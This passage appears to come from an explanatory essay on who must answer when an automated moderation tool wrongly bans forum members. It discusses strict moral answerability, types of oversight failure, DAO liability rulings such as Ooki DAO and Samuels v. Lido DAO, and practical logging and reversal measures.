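The moderator is in a similar position. Her dashboard showed 38 high scores, but not that all the posts linked to a recall notice. Members demand that she resign, and the company points out that its customers "remain in control" of automatic bans. This is true in that she could have switched them off. She bears some blame for switching them on, but she based that decision on a model the company has since replaced. A fair inquiry would ask the company why it changed the model without telling her, and ask the other moderators why they let one person run the tool alone.

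### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to make sure that somebody always has to answer, even when nobody deserves blame. They hold that whoever sets an agent's rules owes an account of the harm it does within the area that person was supposed to protect. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea that Kiener developed in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

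- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition mentions fault. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The parents may ask the driver what happened and what precautions he took, and he has a duty to reply. He can reply simply that he did everything he could and it wasn't enough. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again.

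Strict answerability differs from strict legal liability, which can require a person to pay compensation or accept punishment however careful they were. Under strict answerability, a driver who proves he was careful avoids blame but still has a duty to answer.

The person who answers can justify the decision, or admit it was wrong but show that the mistake was excusable. Baum and colleagues also allow the reply that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that guarding against it was someone else's role. If none of these is true, the person who answers owes an apology. The club has a right to an answer even if no one can reconstruct the model's workings, so "the AI did it and we don't know why" can be part of an answer but not a reason to refuse one.

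Several people can be fully answerable for the same harm. Kiener argues that holding the company more responsible does not make the moderator less responsible. In practice, though, each may send whoever was harmed to the other. Kiener suggests first asking those who contributed most, but outsiders can rarely tell who they are. A forum would do better to name one person who must reply within a few days and then get answers from everyone else.

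Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge and say that shared oversight needs further work. On a forum, the members who voted for the rule are a hard case. If 600 people voted for it, each made a tiny contribution, which is enough on Kiener's view. Whether they are answerable then depends on the second condition, and casting one vote probably does not give an ordinary member a duty to guard against mistaken bans. Moderators and rule-writers do have that duty, because they accepted roles that include it.

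### Finding out what failed

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which point to different people. Any of them could have led to the 38 bans.

| Kind of failure | What it would look like in the forum | Who mainly has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the rules are incomplete or unsuitable | The rule bans groups of new accounts that post the same link and makes no exception for safety notices | Whoever wrote and approved the rule |
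| Translation: the system can't put the rules into a form the agent can follow | The rule has an exception, but the tool accepts only a list of forbidden patterns and drops it | The company |
| Compliance: the agent has the rules and doesn't follow them | The tool received the exception and banned the club anyway | The company |
| Inspection: nobody compares the agent's actions with the rules | The tool banned two smaller clubs last month, and no one read the log | The moderators, or the company if the log was unreadable |

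The forum can often tell these failures apart by running the same posts through the tool again. If the bans disappear once someone adds an exception for safety notices, the rule was at fault. If the exception was already there, the company has to find out whether the tool lost it or failed to apply it. More than one failure can occur at once, and in this case leaving the log unread would have made a small mistake much worse.

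In another possible case, nothing failed. The rule was reasonable, the tool followed it as well as anyone could expect, and the moderators read the logs, but 38 people still lost their accounts. Baum and colleagues designed strict answerability for cases like this, but these are also the cases where it is most open to objection.

### Is it fair to make people answer for bad luck?

A second forum could have the same rule, the same tool and equally careful moderators. If, by pure luck, no touring club joined it on the night of the update, its moderators would never have to answer for anything.

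The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a reason they couldn't have foreseen. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier, because taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons. The moderator couldn't have foreseen the club, but she could take precautions against wrongful bans in general, for instance by limiting how many accounts the tool may ban in an hour. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what we expect of the lorry driver, and concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

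Baum and colleagues admit that their approach shifts the role of luck instead of removing it. A moderator may have to answer for a decision because she was unlucky, but that shouldn't count against her answer. If she took the same precautions as a luckier moderator, she can say so, and nobody should conclude from the result that her precautions must have been poor.

This defence works only if answering is much less unpleasant than being blamed. For a volunteer who faces a hundred hostile posts, the questioning is already a punishment, and it falls on her by luck. A forum can reduce the unfairness by letting the team reply together, in writing, and by moderating the thread where members discuss the reply. Without these protections, strict answerability could turn the moderator into the crumple zone that Elish describes.

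### What courts have done with DAOs

Courts can make people pay for a decision as well as explain it, but a DAO seems to have no one for a court to hold responsible. Two American cases have tested whether this is true.

The company bZeroX ran a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, and one of the company's founders told members that regulators would then find nobody able to comply with their demands. But in September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, settled with the company and its founders over illegal trading. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that the CFTC's order described the DAO as an "unincorporated association". The CFTC also sued the DAO, and delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's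 website and a post in its forum.

On 20 December 2022 a federal court in California accepted this delivery and held that the DAO could be sued as an association. Nobody appeared to defend it, so the court heard only one side and entered a default judgment in June 2023. It imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down. The judgment was against the DAO, not individual voters.

The ruling on Lido, the staking service with the "rage quit", went further towards holding individuals responsible. Andrew Samuels, who had bought about 132 LDO tokens and sold them at a loss, sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. The company Dolphin replied that Lido was only software and could not be sued. On 18 November 2024, the judge rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024) because Lido allegedly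 held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees.

Under California law, people who run a business together for profit form a partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner can be liable for all its debts. Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged such a partnership. He let the claims against three investors go ahead because they had allegedly taken part in running it. Paradigm, which had bought 10% of all LDO, had allegedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens.

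The order decided only whether the case could continue and found nobody liable. A lawyer quoted by DL News stressed that it set no precedent. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, whose firm was a defendant, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make a member liable, ForkLog reports, but the order doesn't go that far. Chhabria wrote that holding LDO did not automatically make someone a partner, though he left open that later evidence might widen the partnership to everyone who had voted, or even to every holder.

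This leaves a holder who reads proposals and votes on them more exposed to liability than one who ignores them, although human control depends on members reading and voting. A partner who has to pay can demand contributions from the others, but must first identify the people behind the anonymous accounts.

Later rulings have differed. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of securities claims against Uniswap's developers and investors. Buyers had sued them over fraudulent tokens that strangers had traded through Uniswap's contracts. Writing a general-purpose contract did not make the developers liable under those laws for how others used it. But voters who move money can get into legal trouble even if code carries out the transfer, which is why the 2026 court assurance to Arbitrum's members about the frozen ether mattered.

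### What a legal form changes

A DAO can protect its members by becoming a legal entity. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. In July 2024 the state added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. A DUNA can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Its members don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it, though they remain liable for their own wrongdoing. Jennings recommended this form in response to the Lido ruling, and Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt it in September 2025. They set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for taxes and legal defence, which few small groups could afford.

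Giving a DAO a legal form removes much of the personal liability that members risk by taking part, and it gives victims a specific entity to sue. But it also limits what victims can recover to the DAO's own assets, so if a faulty smart contract has emptied the treasury, they may win their case and get nothing. A legal form doesn't provide anyone who can explain the contract, either. A hobby forum is unlikely to need protection against partnership claims, since it doesn't run a business for profit, but it has the same difficulty finding someone who can explain its software.

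### Making answers possible

Four practices would have helped the touring club, though all of them cost volunteers time and most of them reduce someone's privacy.

| Practice | What it would have done for the club | Cost to volunteers | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each automated rule | Given it one person to write to | Regular reviews, and complaints in the owner's inbox | Exposes the owner to harassment |
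| A log of what the software did and which version did it | Shown that the bans began after the update | Setting the log up and reading it | Keeps deleted posts and false accusations |
| Published reasons | Told it which posts and which rule led to the bans | Writing or checking the reasons | Can reveal what a member did, or is wrongly said to have done |
| Power to reverse | Restored all 38 accounts on Saturday morning | Someone has to be available, including at weekends | Reviewers may need to read members' histories |

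The owner of an automated rule can use a stable pseudonym, as Wikipedia's bot operators do, because members can still reach her. She needs the authority to switch the rule off, or she will be blamed for decisions she can't stop. If a forum has 24 automated rules and each takes half an hour to review every three months, the reviews take 48 hours a year, which is manageable for a team of six but a burden for one person. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over within a month, the rule should stop running.

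Logs are the easiest of the four to create, but people have to be able to read them. Baum and colleagues point out that a million machine-readable justifications are no use to someone who has to inspect them. A forum could record every action briefly and keep the full posts only for bans. It should keep them for as long as a member may appeal and then delete them, since keeping them longer mostly adds to the harm if someone leaks them.

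Detailed reasons for a ban help the banned member, but they can hurt him if others read them. The forum should therefore send him the full reasons privately and publish only the rule, the number of bans and the number it reversed. If he disputes the ban in public and moderators want to publish his record to defend themselves, they should ask him first.

The power to reverse decisions is the most valuable of these practices, because the club would rather have its accounts back than a perfect explanation. It should cover a whole batch at once, since undoing bans one by one is slow for 38 and impractical for 3,800. Giving more people this power speeds up the response, but it also creates more accounts that a spammer could steal to let his friends back in. A forum might let any moderator lift up to fifty bans and require a second moderator for more.

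All this can degenerate into what Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre, where owners never review their rules and nobody reads the logs. Members can check for this by asking when an owner last changed a rule because of something in the log.

### When less accountability is a fair price

For small decisions, these practices can be a greater burden than the mistakes themselves. Say the forum's filter hides 500 suspected spam posts a day, five of which aren't spam. Writing an individual reason for each post would take more than eight hours at a minute apiece, almost all of it spent on spammers. If authors can restore a hidden post themselves with one click, fixing a mistake takes them a few seconds, and they may not care whose fault it was.

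Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's philosophical defence of this position. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if it reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still in dispute.

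Their objection is weaker for a spam filter than for a ban. The filter makes so many small decisions that the forum can learn what level of care is reasonable by trying different thresholds and counting the mistakes. The forum can't learn about permanent bans this way without expelling innocent people.

The requirement to protect each person also matters more than it would seem from the average, which can hide errors concentrated on a few members. If five wrongly hidden posts a day were spread evenly over 5,000 members, each member would lose one about every three years. If they all fell on twenty members who write in Polish, each would lose one every four days. The forum can stop explaining individual removals, but someone still has to answer for the error rate and for how the errors are distributed among members.

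It also has to keep small decisions from having serious consequences. If the forum later lets its software ban anyone who has had ten posts hidden, the Polish speakers could lose their accounts within six weeks because of decisions that nobody thought worth explaining.
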